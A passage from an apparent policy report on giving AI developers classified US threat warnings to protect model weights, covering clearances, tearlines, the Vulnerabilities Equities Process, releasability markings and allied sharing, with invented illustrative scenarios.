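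At the March meeting of NISPPAC, the programme's advisory committee of officials and contractors, an industry member said that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months (NISPPAC, 2026). He also warned that a new government tool for assessing electronic leaks was on course to rate every case as high risk, which would force companies into expensive rebuilding. Contractors had been complaining for more than a year about delays in giving staff access to SCI. A pilot in the Department of the Air Force had cut those delays by 60% to 80%, and a Pentagon official promised to promote it elsewhere.

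A developer could send its staff to read classified reports in a government secure room instead of building its own. That would be enough for a monthly briefing, but much less useful during a break-in, when staff might need to compare a report with the company's own records several times a day.

### Foreign investors and directors

Before DCSA clears a company, it reviews the company's foreign ownership, control or influence. The company fills in a form about its foreign shareholders, debts, income and agreements. DCSA then assesses whether a foreign interest has the power to affect the company's decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. Even a minority investor can have that power. DCSA also considers whether the investor's government has a record of spying on the United States.

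If foreign ownership is the problem, the usual remedies depend on how much power the investor has:

| Foreign investor's position | Possible remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot appoint a director | Board resolution | The board certifies every year that the investor has no access to classified information |
| Can appoint a director but does not control the company | Security control agreement | At least one cleared American joins as an outside director |
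| Controls the company and keeps a voice on the board | Special security agreement | The investor cannot have a majority on the board, and access to Top Secret information generally takes a further official decision |
| Controls the company but gives up its votes | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans vote the shares, and the company's access is not restricted |

Suppose a foreign state's investment fund owns 8% of a developer and appoints one director. A security control agreement might be enough, but the company would also need a security committee of cleared directors and a plan for separating its communications from the fund's. DCSA can let the board exclude the fund's director from classified information, so he could vote on a $500 million security budget without knowing what threat had prompted it.

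The form could be a serious burden for an AI developer. One question asks about agreements with foreign persons, and contractors told NISPPAC that answering it takes months of internal work on irrelevant commercial deals. A developer with business customers in a hundred countries would have far more agreements to review. Companies must also report significant changes within 30 days, which is awkward for a developer that is constantly raising money abroad.

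Some companies put their government work in a separate subsidiary to make this easier, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*. For an AI developer, this could keep classified information from the engineers who protect the weights. The parent would probably employ those engineers, and the subsidiary could not pass classified information to a parent that lacks a suitable clearance.

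### The route for companies without classified contracts

Some private firms can use a lighter route. Executive Order 13549 of 2010 set up a programme for sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private-sector bodies. Under Executive Order 13691 of 2015, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can clear people at companies that run critical infrastructure and share classified information with them to improve cybersecurity. DHS takes on many duties that the company's own security officer would otherwise handle.

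This route would suit a developer that wants occasional warnings and has no other classified work. But DHS decides who may take part, and a developer would have to persuade it that its systems count as critical infrastructure. The 2015 order is about cybersecurity, so it fits a warning about hackers better than one about a bribed researcher. Someone who receives classified information this way still cannot share it with uncleared colleagues.

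Agencies also have separate powers to show classified information to a particular person. An official could use them to warn a chief executive, but a single conversation would not give the company's security team anything to work from.

### How long it takes and what it costs

The latest DCSA figures for industry, reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, are averages for new applicants:

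| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

These figures look much worse than the 227 and 156 days in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), but those earlier figures left out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives shorter government-wide times, with investigations taking 60 days for high-risk posts, which include those needing Top Secret clearances, and 40 days for moderate-risk ones. These times also exclude the slowest cases, and they cover only the investigation. The government's overall averages include large numbers of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance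 Process* (2026), so a developer should plan around the industry figures.

Agencies' data on vetting times may not be reliable. According to the trade blog post *What DCSA Actually Does*, GAO found in December 2025 that 86% of it was inaccurate.

DCSA may grant temporary access for up to a year while an investigation continues, provided nothing adverse has turned up. The responsible agency decides separately whether this access extends to SCI.

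DCSA publishes no processing time for facility clearances. ISI's *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck* gives an unofficial average of 120 to 180 days or more, but ISI sells services to cleared companies. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that DCSA returns 67% of applications as incomplete.

Clearance investigations are fairly cheap. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* listed $5,355 for Top Secret and $415 for Secret in fiscal 2025, excluding any charge for the clearance decision. According to NIH's *For Administrators*, rates were due to rise by 10% in 2026, and DCSA (2025) planned to keep them there for 2027. That works out at about $5,891 and $457 now. DCSA also lists continuous vetting, which automatically checks records for new problems, at $91.80 per person a year.

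### An invented developer with 3,000 staff

Suppose a developer with 3,000 staff wants to clear 40 of them, 30 to Top Secret and 10 to Secret. An agency has agreed to sponsor the developer, DCSA accepts its application the first time, and it has no unresolved foreign ownership problem. Nobody gets temporary access. Three managers need Top Secret clearances before DCSA can clear the company, and they submit their requests on day 45, the deadline in DCSA's roadmap (2023).

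At the average speed, investigations and decisions take another 223 days, so the managers get their clearances on day 268, about nine months after the start. The company gets its clearance the same day. The real date would probably be later, because DCSA has to wait for the slowest of the three. If the developer can begin work on a SCIF only then, and accreditation takes 12 to 18 months, it will have a working SCIF 21 to 27 months after it started, by which time it may have replaced the model it first wanted to protect.

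Investigating all 40 people would cost about $181,000, and continuous vetting about $3,700 a year. *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company* reports that DCSA bills the government for the investigations, and that the larger costs are overhead and the wages of people waiting for clearance. This estimate assumes that the developer employs four full-time security staff for the programme at $250,000 each and hires ten specialists at $400,000 a year, who can do only half their work during the 243-day wait. The other 30 people carry on with their existing jobs.

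The security staff then cost $1 million a year, and the lost work costs about $1.3 million. The total of $2.3 million excludes the SCIF, whose price would depend on the building. This total is about 3% of RAND's figure for the cost of training GPT-4, so money is unlikely to stop a frontier developer, and the delay is a much better reason to hesitate.

The director of the Pentagon office that hears clearance appeals told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. At that rate, if the cases are independent, there is about a 55% chance that at least one of the 40 applicants will not get a clearance. The risk may be higher for researchers with many foreign contacts.

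### When the security officer cannot explain

Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign intelligence service is entering AI training clusters by taking over a particular management chip, which engineers use to restart servers remotely. An AI developer's security officer reads this in a SCIF. Her company has thousands of these chips, but none of the engineers who maintain them has a clearance.

She cannot simply tell the engineers about the warning, or declassify it because she thinks it is harmless. Even if its marked declassification date has passed, she must ask the government before sharing it. If a newspaper publishes the technique, the engineers can read the article, but she cannot confirm that it is true and must keep protecting the information until officials tell her otherwise.

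She might order the engineers to disable the chips without giving a reason. The engineers use the chips every day, so they would object, and they might leave some running on an old test cluster that nobody thinks is important. The order could also reveal the secret if everyone knew she had just come from an NSA briefing.

She might do better to order a review of all remote access to the servers, which she could justify with ordinary public reasons. The engineers would probably find the chips eventually, but they might spend the first three weeks checking passwords. She could also ask the NSA for a tearline, a version of the warning at a lower classification. Its usefulness would depend on what the NSA was willing to release and how quickly.

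The security officer may have trouble understanding the warning as well. If she does not know how the training cluster works, she may miss that the technique also affects the machines that hold backup copies of the weights. An engineer cleared to read the report might notice this quickly. A cleared security office therefore needs people who know the company's systems well.

### Hiring, nationality and publication

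The citizenship rules would probably affect an AI developer's staff more than any other requirement. A non-citizen can get limited access only in rare cases, when they have unusual skills urgently needed for a government contract and no suitable American is readily available. Even then, the access excludes all Top Secret and intelligence information. If the developer's best expert on its storage system is Canadian, she cannot read an intelligence report about a foreign intelligence service trying to break into that system. Clearances from allied governments may help in some cases, but they do not remove this restriction.

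Companies must also make every effort to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require classified access. A developer could comply by giving those duties to a small team of US citizens, but over time managers might prefer citizens for any important infrastructure job in case it later needs a clearance. That would leave fewer people to protect the weights, and some excellent engineers might leave the company.

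A company can request a clearance for someone who has accepted a written job offer, but a Top Secret decision takes eight months on average. Few engineers with other offers will wait that long, so the developer will probably have to employ them on unclassified work in the meantime. Some employees may not want a clearance, because it subjects them to continuous checks and requires them to report foreign travel. If an employee withdraws from the process, the company must report the withdrawal and the reason for it.

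Work connected with a classified agreement takes longer to publish because the company needs government approval before releasing even unclassified information about it, including in sales brochures and reports to shareholders. The company can usually announce that it has an agreement and describe the subject in general terms. A paper on an unrelated training method should not need review under this rule. But if an engineer who has read the warning about the management chips wants to publish advice on securing AI clusters, the company might need approval for a paper it could have released freely a year earlier.

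### A small group or a larger one

The main argument for clearing only a few people is that every additional reader could leak the secret or become a target for foreign recruiters. A small group also leaves most researchers free to travel and publish. The rules favour a small group, because a company must request as few clearances as it can and may not build up a reserve of cleared employees. But a company with more cleared employees can respond faster and is less likely to misunderstand a warning.

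Where the cleared people work matters a great deal. Suppose the invented company has 30 engineering teams running the systems that store and train models, and 12 of its 40 cleared employees are engineers on these teams, each on a different team. If a warning concerns one of the 30 teams at random, the chance that someone on it can read the warning is 40%. If the repair needs two teams, the chance that both have a cleared engineer is only about 15%.

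Clearing one person in each of the other 18 teams would raise both figures to 100%. The investigations would cost about $106,000 more, and still fewer than 2% of the company's staff would have clearances. Adding 18 analysts to the central security office instead would leave the figures at 40% and 15%.

A small group of cleared engineers spread across the engineering teams therefore seems better than a closed security office or clearance for hundreds of people. These engineers still could not explain a warning to their teammates, but they could make some repairs themselves and would know which instructions their colleagues could follow without the classified details. To get them cleared, the developer would have to show that each one needs access to do the work described in its agreement with the government. That would be difficult if the agreement covered only "threat briefings for the security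 office", so the developer should have the engineering teams included from the start.

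## Protecting sources and keeping software flaws secret

The security officer who read about the management chips can explain the problem to her engineers only if the NSA writes a version they are allowed to see. How much detail the NSA includes depends largely on how it learned of the problem. If the warning came from someone inside the foreign intelligence service, the details that would help the engineers most could get that person killed. The NSA may also say little because it uses the chip flaw in its own operations.

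### One warning at three levels of detail

In this invented case, six foreign officers meet to plan a break-in, and one of them is an American informant. He reports that on the night of 20 March the service will enter a particular developer's training cluster through a flaw in one manufacturer's management chip. About 60 people in the service know about the flaw. The NSA could write the warning in three ways:

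| Version | What it tells the developer | What the engineers could do | Possible informants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | The company, the chip and the date | Disable the chips in time and watch for the attempt | 6 |
| Partial version | A foreign service can enter AI clusters through this chip | Isolate the chips, without knowing how urgent it is | 60 |
| General version | Foreign services are interested in AI clusters, so companies should secure remote access | Very little that they should not be doing already | Thousands |

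The partial version is a good compromise here because the engineers mostly need to know about the chip, while revealing the company and the date would endanger the informant. If only the six officers knew about the flaw, naming the chip would be as dangerous as giving the date.

A developer can also give the informant away by acting on the warning. Suppose the foreign service initially sees a 5% chance that it has an informant, and that an informant would always lead to a warning. A warned developer would certainly disable the chips on 20 March, while an unwarned one would have a 1% chance of doing so. When the break-in fails, the service should raise its estimate to about 84%. But if the developer disables the chips during a month of general maintenance, which an unwarned developer would have a 20% chance of doing anyway, the estimate rises only to about 21%. The slower repair is much safer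 for the informant, but it has to start early enough to stop the break-in.

### Tearlines

The partial version is called a tearline, after the line on a printed report where an official could tear off the part for wider release. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the U.S. intelligence agencies, set the rules in a 2012 directive, *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (ICD 209). A tearline must give the substance of the original report and stay consistent with it, while leaving out anything that identifies the source.

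Agencies should normally issue threat reports with tearlines, and recipients can ask for one if it is missing. The agency that wrote the report generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours to answer an urgent one, such as one about an imminent threat to critical infrastructure. The requester can suggest wording, so the security officer's contact at the NSA could propose a sentence that names the chip and nothing else. An agency that refuses must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the head of that agency.

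For an AI developer, the exceptions matter more than the deadlines. Agencies may leave out counterintelligence information and sensitive compartmented information, and a report about foreign spies targeting a company could easily fall under both exceptions. Another provision helps the developer by requiring agencies to attach an unclassified tearline to unevaluated domestic threat reports that identify specific targets or methods of attack. The tearline must indicate how credible the source is. But an agency could apparently satisfy this rule and still use the exceptions to remove the chip's name.

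### The duty to warn

American intelligence agencies have a duty to warn people about some threats. ODNI's *Duty to Warn*, a 2015 directive known as ICD 191, applies when an agency has credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The intended victim need not be American, and the target can be a place of business. An agency that knew foreign agents planned to burn down a data centre with people inside would have to warn those people or whoever was responsible for protecting them, but the duty would not apply if the agents planned only to copy a model's weights from the building.

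Even when the duty applies, an agency can waive it if a warning would unduly endanger its sources, methods or operations. It can also deliver the warning anonymously if it can't protect them any other way. An anonymous warning would work poorly for our developer, because its engineers should be very suspicious of an anonymous message telling them to reconfigure their servers.

The procedure for waiving the duty to warn would be worth copying for the theft of model weights. One senior officer confirms that the information is good enough for a meaningful warning, and a different one should decide whether to waive the duty. Unless there is a reason for a waiver, the agency must resolve doubts in favour of warning the victim, and it must record its reasons for not warning. Agencies could still protect their informants, but an inspector could later check how often they had decided not to warn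 a developer.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Intelligence agencies find or buy zero-days, which are flaws in commercial software that the makers do not know about. An agency can use a zero-day to break into a target's computers, or tell the maker so that it can write a patch, which gradually makes the flaw useless to the agency. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which it set up in 2010. It published a revised charter in November 2017.

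The board that decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret includes the CIA, the Justice Department and the Pentagon (with the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command), which all have uses for zero-days. Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce, State and Energy are also members, but nobody from outside the government is. When the White House released the charter, it stressed that departments with protective missions take part. The NSA, which has an interest in both disclosure and secrecy, serves as the board's secretariat.

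The charter lists four kinds of consideration:

- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a patch.
- **Intelligence and law enforcement:** what the flaw lets agencies do, whether they have another way to do it, and whether disclosure would reveal a source or method.
- **Industry:** how companies would react if they learned that the government had known.
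- **Foreign relations:** how other countries would react.

The government discloses software flaws by default unless it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the procedure. An agency submits a flaw with its recommendation, the secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more business days to respond. If the agencies cannot agree, the board votes. If the decision is to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. Otherwise, the board reconsiders the decision after a year, or within one business day if the government learns that criminals or foreign services are exploiting the flaw.

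The process exempts from review any flaw that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or that a foreign government shares under a memorandum of understanding. According to Zero Day, sellers insist on non-disclosure agreements when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that other buyers may already have, and there are some of the strongest reasons to disclose those.

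Congress has made only the reporting mandatory. Under section 3316a of title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence gives the intelligence committees a classified report each year on how many flaws agencies submitted, disclosed and excluded from review. The public is supposed to learn only how many flaws agencies disclosed and how many of those the makers are known to have patched.

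The latest public count appears to be for fiscal 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws, according to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws the board had kept secret in earlier years and then reconsidered. ODNI could not give the second number because the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

The government has claimed in the past that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If the board disclosed exactly 90% of new flaws in 2023, its 29 new disclosures would mean it kept about three secret, compared with 29 if it disclosed only half. Nobody outside the government can tell which is closer, and neither count would include the exempt flaws.

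### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows file-sharing software, is the best-known example of the danger of keeping a flaw secret. According to officials who spoke to The Washington Post in May 2017, the NSA used the tool for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft published a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which had been releasing NSA tools since the previous August, published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked victims' files for ransom. WannaCry reached about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in England. The U.S. government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

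The White House published the new VEP charter that November, after calls for transparency that Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) linked to the Shadow Brokers. The original process probably did not give EternalBlue a proper review when the NSA began using it. If the officials' account is right, the NSA had it by about early 2012. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and only internally.

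By keeping the flaw secret, the NSA exposed WannaCry's victims to a risk they did not know about. If it had told Microsoft in 2012, users would have had years to install the patch. But many organisations had still not installed it when WannaCry struck, 59 days after Microsoft released it, so disclosure alone would not have protected everyone.

EternalBlue is mainly evidence that agencies should consider the risk of theft when deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. It is weak evidence about how often attackers find the same flaws independently, because WannaCry's makers used a stolen tool. It also does not show whether keeping the flaw secret was a mistake overall, because the public does not know what the NSA learned by using it.

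### The agencies and their critics

The agencies argue that some targets are almost impossible to watch without using secret software flaws. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) records that Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, argued for keeping some flaws secret to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quotes an official who said the government had already "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws.

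Critics answer that the agencies want trust but don't provide the information that would justify it. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public does not know how often agencies with offensive missions outvote the defensive ones. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the board can judge the risk at all. Even Microsoft finds it hard to tell how many other companies have built a piece of vulnerable code into their products.

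The default of disclosing flaws could also change, because a president can rewrite the VEP without asking Congress. Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar who used to work at CISA, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration keeping flaws secret unless it had a reason to disclose them.

The critics have the better argument on transparency, because a foreign service would learn almost nothing about which software to distrust if the board published how many flaws it kept secret or how often its members disagreed. Their case for disclosing nearly every flaw is harder to judge without knowing what intelligence the flaws produce.

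### A tool for the agency and a route to the weights

The two kinds of secret can be closely connected. In another version of the management chip case, the NSA has no informant. The foreign service's own servers contain the same chip, and the NSA has been using the flaw to read the service's plans, which is how it learned that the developer is in danger. If the NSA tells the manufacturer about the flaw, the developer eventually becomes safer, but the NSA may not learn about the service's next target.

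The VEP board would have to weigh this, and its criteria could lead it to underestimate the harm to AI developers. A flaw in Windows affects hundreds of millions of users, whereas a flaw in specialised software for AI clusters may affect only a few large users, each of which could lose its model's weights. A board that focused too much on the number of users would rank the second flaw too low.

A security baseline might omit the chip because the people who wrote it did not know about the flaw, or because those who knew were not allowed to mention it. A developer could then pass every inspection and remain open to an attack that part of the government knew about. Officials could partly avoid this by requiring developers to put all remote management on a separate network that cannot reach the model weights. This requirement is ordinary good practice, so it would not reveal which chip they were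 worried about. It would help less with a flaw in cloud software that the developer rents and cannot reconfigure.

Public records contain many flaws of this general kind. Researchers disclosed 212 in the software that runs AI models for users in the first eight months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), citing figures from Google's threat intelligence group. Nearly a quarter involved weaknesses that can let an attacker, for example, extract saved copies of a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reported that Google had not yet seen anyone exploit a zero-day in AI infrastructure. For now, patching promptly probably matters more to most developers than the NSA's secrets, although Google would be most likely to miss an operation by a capable state.

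The VEP board can also tell only selected organisations about a flaw. This would suit frontier AI developers because there are few of them. But if every developer isolated the same chip in the same week, the foreign service would notice, just as it would notice a sudden change on 20 March.

### Gold Eagle and the VEP

In Executive Order 14409, President Trump created a second route for software flaws, the Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, without explaining how it relates to the first. Section 2(d) of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director a part in setting up the clearinghouse. Gold Eagle coordinates scanning for flaws, confirms them and prioritises patches. According to CyberScoop, the White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports.

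The order does not mention the VEP. When a developer reports a flaw to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse is clearly meant to get it fixed, but nothing in the order stops the NSA from using the flaw until the patch is ready. It is also unclear whether a flaw that Gold Eagle finds through its own scanning counts as a government discovery that should go to the VEP board.

The case is harder when a company reports a flaw that the NSA already holds. The report does not show that anyone is exploiting the flaw, so it would not trigger the VEP's one-day review. The NSA would know that the flaw would soon stop being secret, and could be tempted to give the patch a low priority. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The government could remove much of the doubt by promising that every flaw reported to Gold Eagle will go to the software's maker by a fixed deadline, whatever the NSA prefers.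 Companies would then have less reason to fear that they were supplying an intelligence agency with tools.

Gold Eagle also has more ordinary problems. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funding for the programme, and warned that collecting sensitive data in federal systems could attract attackers. A list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be more valuable to them than EternalBlue was.

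### When AI finds flaws quickly

AI makes it more likely that someone else will find a flaw the government is keeping secret. Help Net Security reported that monthly disclosures of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Different teams can also find the same flaws. In Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a security vendor claims that its team reproduced flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model and that the team discovered 12 more in the same programs. The vendor sells this kind of work, and reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding it independently.

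Faster discovery also makes it easier for an agency to replace a flaw it discloses, which strengthens the case for disclosure. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the coming surge in AI-found flaws requires changes to the process for keeping them secret.

However, disclosure helps only if somebody fixes the flaw. The same vendor says fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos found have been fully patched. Attackers can also learn from a patch where the flaw was. Google's researchers think most of the recent growth in attacks comes from flaws that are already public, and one group exploited an AI-found flaw in remote access software within four days of its disclosure. If a cloud provider can patch all its servers overnight, an agency has little excuse for keeping a flaw in them secret. A chip that takes two years to replace is a harder case, and telling the affected companies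 privately may be safer than announcing the problem.

The VEP's yearly review looks too slow for either case. According to Zero Day, a 2017 RAND study found that one set of secret flaws generally lasted seven years or more before someone disclosed them or a new version of the software happened to remove them. If seven years is the average and the risk is constant, about 13% of flaws would be disclosed or removed between one annual review and the next. If AI cut the average to one year, 63% would be. Reviewing each flaw every three months would lower that to 22% between reviews.

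## Sharing intelligence with AI developers that work in several countries

An AI developer may get a detailed warning from the NSA and be unable to send it to its own engineers in London. Many American intelligence reports carry both a classification level and a releasability marking, which limits the nationalities that may see them. An engineer who could pass every background check may be ineligible because of her nationality.

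### Markings and nationality

NOFORN means that no foreign national may see the material. REL TO, followed by a list of countries, allows agencies to release it to those countries. An official leaflet, *A Quick Reference Guide to Two Dissemination Controls*, gives the example "SECRET//REL TO USA, JPN" for a Secret passage that agencies may release to Japan. A document that contains both NOFORN and REL TO passages is marked NOFORN overall, so one NOFORN paragraph can make a whole report look unshareable.

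NOFORN also affects staff inside the United States. The Department of Defense's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*, in answers about controlled unclassified documents, bars green-card holders from reading the material. It allows dual citizens to read it if one citizenship is American and they work for or on behalf of the U.S. government. A dual-citizen engineer whose only job is to protect her employer's model might not count as working on the government's behalf.

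The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share intelligence closely, but membership does not entitle a country to everything the others know. An American agency, for example, can release a report to all four partners, to one of them or to none.

The agency that produced the intelligence usually keeps control of it after sharing it, an arrangement known as originator control. Under ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*, American officials must be confident that a foreign government will get the originating agency's approval before passing the material to anyone else or using it for another purpose.

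### Why a British clearance is not enough

A British clearance means the British government trusts someone with secrets up to a certain level, but it does not commit the United States to sharing any secrets with that person.

The main American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 403, ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*. *On Foreign Disclosure of U.S. Intelligence* (Aftergood, 2015) reports that ODNI issued the directive in March 2013 and made it public in October 2015. It covers sharing with foreign governments, international organisations and coalitions, but not with private foreigners or foreign contractors unless the Director of National Intelligence designates them.

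A British engineer would therefore normally need three decisions before she could read the report. The United States has to release it to the British government and allow that government to show it to the company. British officials then have to decide that the engineer may read it, and her clearance helps only with this last decision.

Some material falls under other rules. The National Disclosure Policy governs classified military information, so a warning from a military command might go through different officials. Agencies can share intelligence derived from collection under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which regulates some American wiretaps, only if the act or its special court permits it.

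### One warning, two offices

Suppose an American developer has its headquarters in San Francisco and a laboratory in London. Both offices run the software that schedules training jobs, and that software has access to the model's weights. Overnight in California, twelve London engineers take turns monitoring it alone. Two are American, five are British, one is Canadian, and the other four come from France, India and Poland.

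Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign intelligence service is stealing the temporary keys that an AI developer's engineers use to log in to its scheduler. The thieves use the keys when it is 2 a.m. in San Francisco and 10 a.m. in London. The NSA sends the developer a warning marked SECRET//NOFORN, and the company's cleared security officer reads it in California.

The marking largely determines whether the engineer on duty in London could read it too:

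| Marking | London engineers with an eligible nationality | Chance that the engineer on duty is one of them |
|---|---|---|
| SECRET//NOFORN | 2 | 17% |
| Secret, releasable to Britain | 7 | 58% |
| Secret, releasable to all the Five Eyes | 8 | 67% |
| Unclassified, with no limits | 12 | 100% |

The first three rows are optimistic because each engineer would also need a suitable clearance and a need-to-know. The two Americans would have to read the report at an approved location, probably the U.S. embassy.

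The security officer can act without telling London why. She could cancel every key and make new ones expire after an hour, but the engineer on duty would still have to decide whether a strange login at 10 a.m. came from a colleague or a thief. She could also move the night watch to cleared Americans in San Francisco. That would take at least three full-time engineers to cover 12 hours a night, or 84 hours a week. The London staff would notice that they had lost the job to Americans, and so would anyone at the laboratory working for the foreign intelligence service.

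She might want the NSA to release the warning to Britain, but a company cannot file the formal request. It would work roughly like this:

1. She tells her NSA contact what London needs to know. If another agency wrote the report, the NSA asks that agency.
2. The originating agency consults any other agency whose work the release could endanger. If the intelligence came from another government, that government has to consent.
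3. Officials decide whether the release would benefit the United States and whether Britain would protect the information. Protecting an American company's model should count as a benefit.
4. The agency normally replies within seven working days. If it refuses, it must give written reasons, and the requester can propose different wording. The Director of National Intelligence settles disputes that the agencies cannot.
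5. If the answer is yes, the British government gets the report. It can brief cleared staff at the laboratory if the American approval covers that.

If the NSA contact submits the request on a Monday, the routine deadline is Wednesday of the following week, which gives the thieves nine more days. In urgent cases, officials can instead follow ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release*.

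The developer's own name could be another obstacle, because the criteria restrict the release of non-public intelligence about a "U.S. person", which in intelligence law generally includes an American company. The developer could probably help by consenting to the release, or the NSA could leave out the name.

The security officer should probably ask first for an unclassified tearline, such as "thieves are using stolen scheduler keys during London mornings". All twelve engineers could read it, and no British official would have to pass it on. A version releasable to Britain could contain more detail but would probably be useless to the French engineer on duty.

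### British and Canadian channels

The London laboratory may also get warnings from the British government, which does not need American permission to share intelligence it collected itself. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, is Britain's technical authority for cyber security, including AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the security service MI5, advises on physical and personnel security. The NCSC would be best placed to warn about stolen keys, and the National Protective Security Authority about a bribed researcher. Neither appears to have published a procedure for giving AI developers classified warnings.

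Conversely, if Britain issued a warning and restricted it to British nationals, the head of the London laboratory might know about the attack while the American security officer did not.

Canada has changed its law to make such warnings easier. Before 2024, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) could tell outsiders about a threat to investigate or reduce it, but not simply to help them protect themselves. A CSIS witness told a parliamentary committee that the old law had "essentially" prohibited the service from sharing even unclassified information outside the federal government, according to openparliament.ca. CSIS lists a few exceptions in a comparison of its powers.

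The new power, in section 19(2.1) of the CSIS Act, lets the service disclose information to "any person or entity" to build resilience against threats, subject to conditions set out by Justice Canada (2024). CSIS must already have given the information to a relevant federal department, and must leave out personal information about Canadians, permanent residents and anyone in Canada. It also cannot name a Canadian company other than the recipient.

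Under these conditions, CSIS could warn a developer with an office in Toronto that a foreign service was recruiting engineers through a fake consultancy abroad. It could not ordinarily identify a Toronto engineer who had taken the consultancy's money, or name a Canadian competitor that had lost data the same way. The Minister of Public Safety can approve a wider disclosure if it is essential in the public interest and that interest clearly outweighs the loss of privacy. CSIS says it must then report the disclosure to an independent review agency.

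CSIS told The Narwhal (2025) that it made 28 disclosures under the new power in 2024. The recipients included religious communities and other levels of government as well as businesses, so probably few of the 28 went to technology companies. The law doesn't override originator control. If the warning about the fake consultancy came from the CIA, CSIS would still need American approval before telling the Toronto office.

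### What five governments publish together

Agencies avoid all these restrictions when they publish public advice. On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from all the Five Eyes countries released guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). On 22 June, their leaders warned in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026) that frontier models would transform cyber attacks and defences within months.

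The June statement recommends five actions: exposing fewer systems, patching faster, replacing unsupported software, controlling who has access, and rehearsing for incidents. The agencies described these as "not new". They named no attacker or incident and gave no technical details for detecting an intrusion. Everyone in our invented London laboratory could read the statement and learn that they should have strong login controls, but they would not learn from it that someone was stealing their keys.

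In September, the NSA, FBI and CISA issued a more specific advisory on their own, accusing China-based AI companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American developers (NSA, 2026). Trump had identified the same danger in NSPM-11.

A joint publication by the five governments can contain specific intelligence, though probably only after each country whose secrets it draws on has agreed. In 2023, the five countries jointly named a Chinese hacking group. The June statement may be vague partly because each government can object to a detail that might expose its sources or harm its relations with China. But the agencies also wrote it for executives in every industry, while the September advisory concerned attacks on American companies.

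### OpenAI's briefings to allied governments

OpenAI had far less trouble sending information to governments. In April 2026 it began briefing Five Eyes governments on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for cyber defence, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*. It also demonstrated the model that week to about 50 defenders from across the U.S. government.

The briefings were meant to get allied governments vetted and signed up to use the model. American government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers, so OpenAI was deciding which officials it could trust. Its head of national security policy also said the company hoped to build channels for sharing threat intelligence across sectors. Axios did not report any government promising OpenAI intelligence in return.

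### Developers outside the Five Eyes

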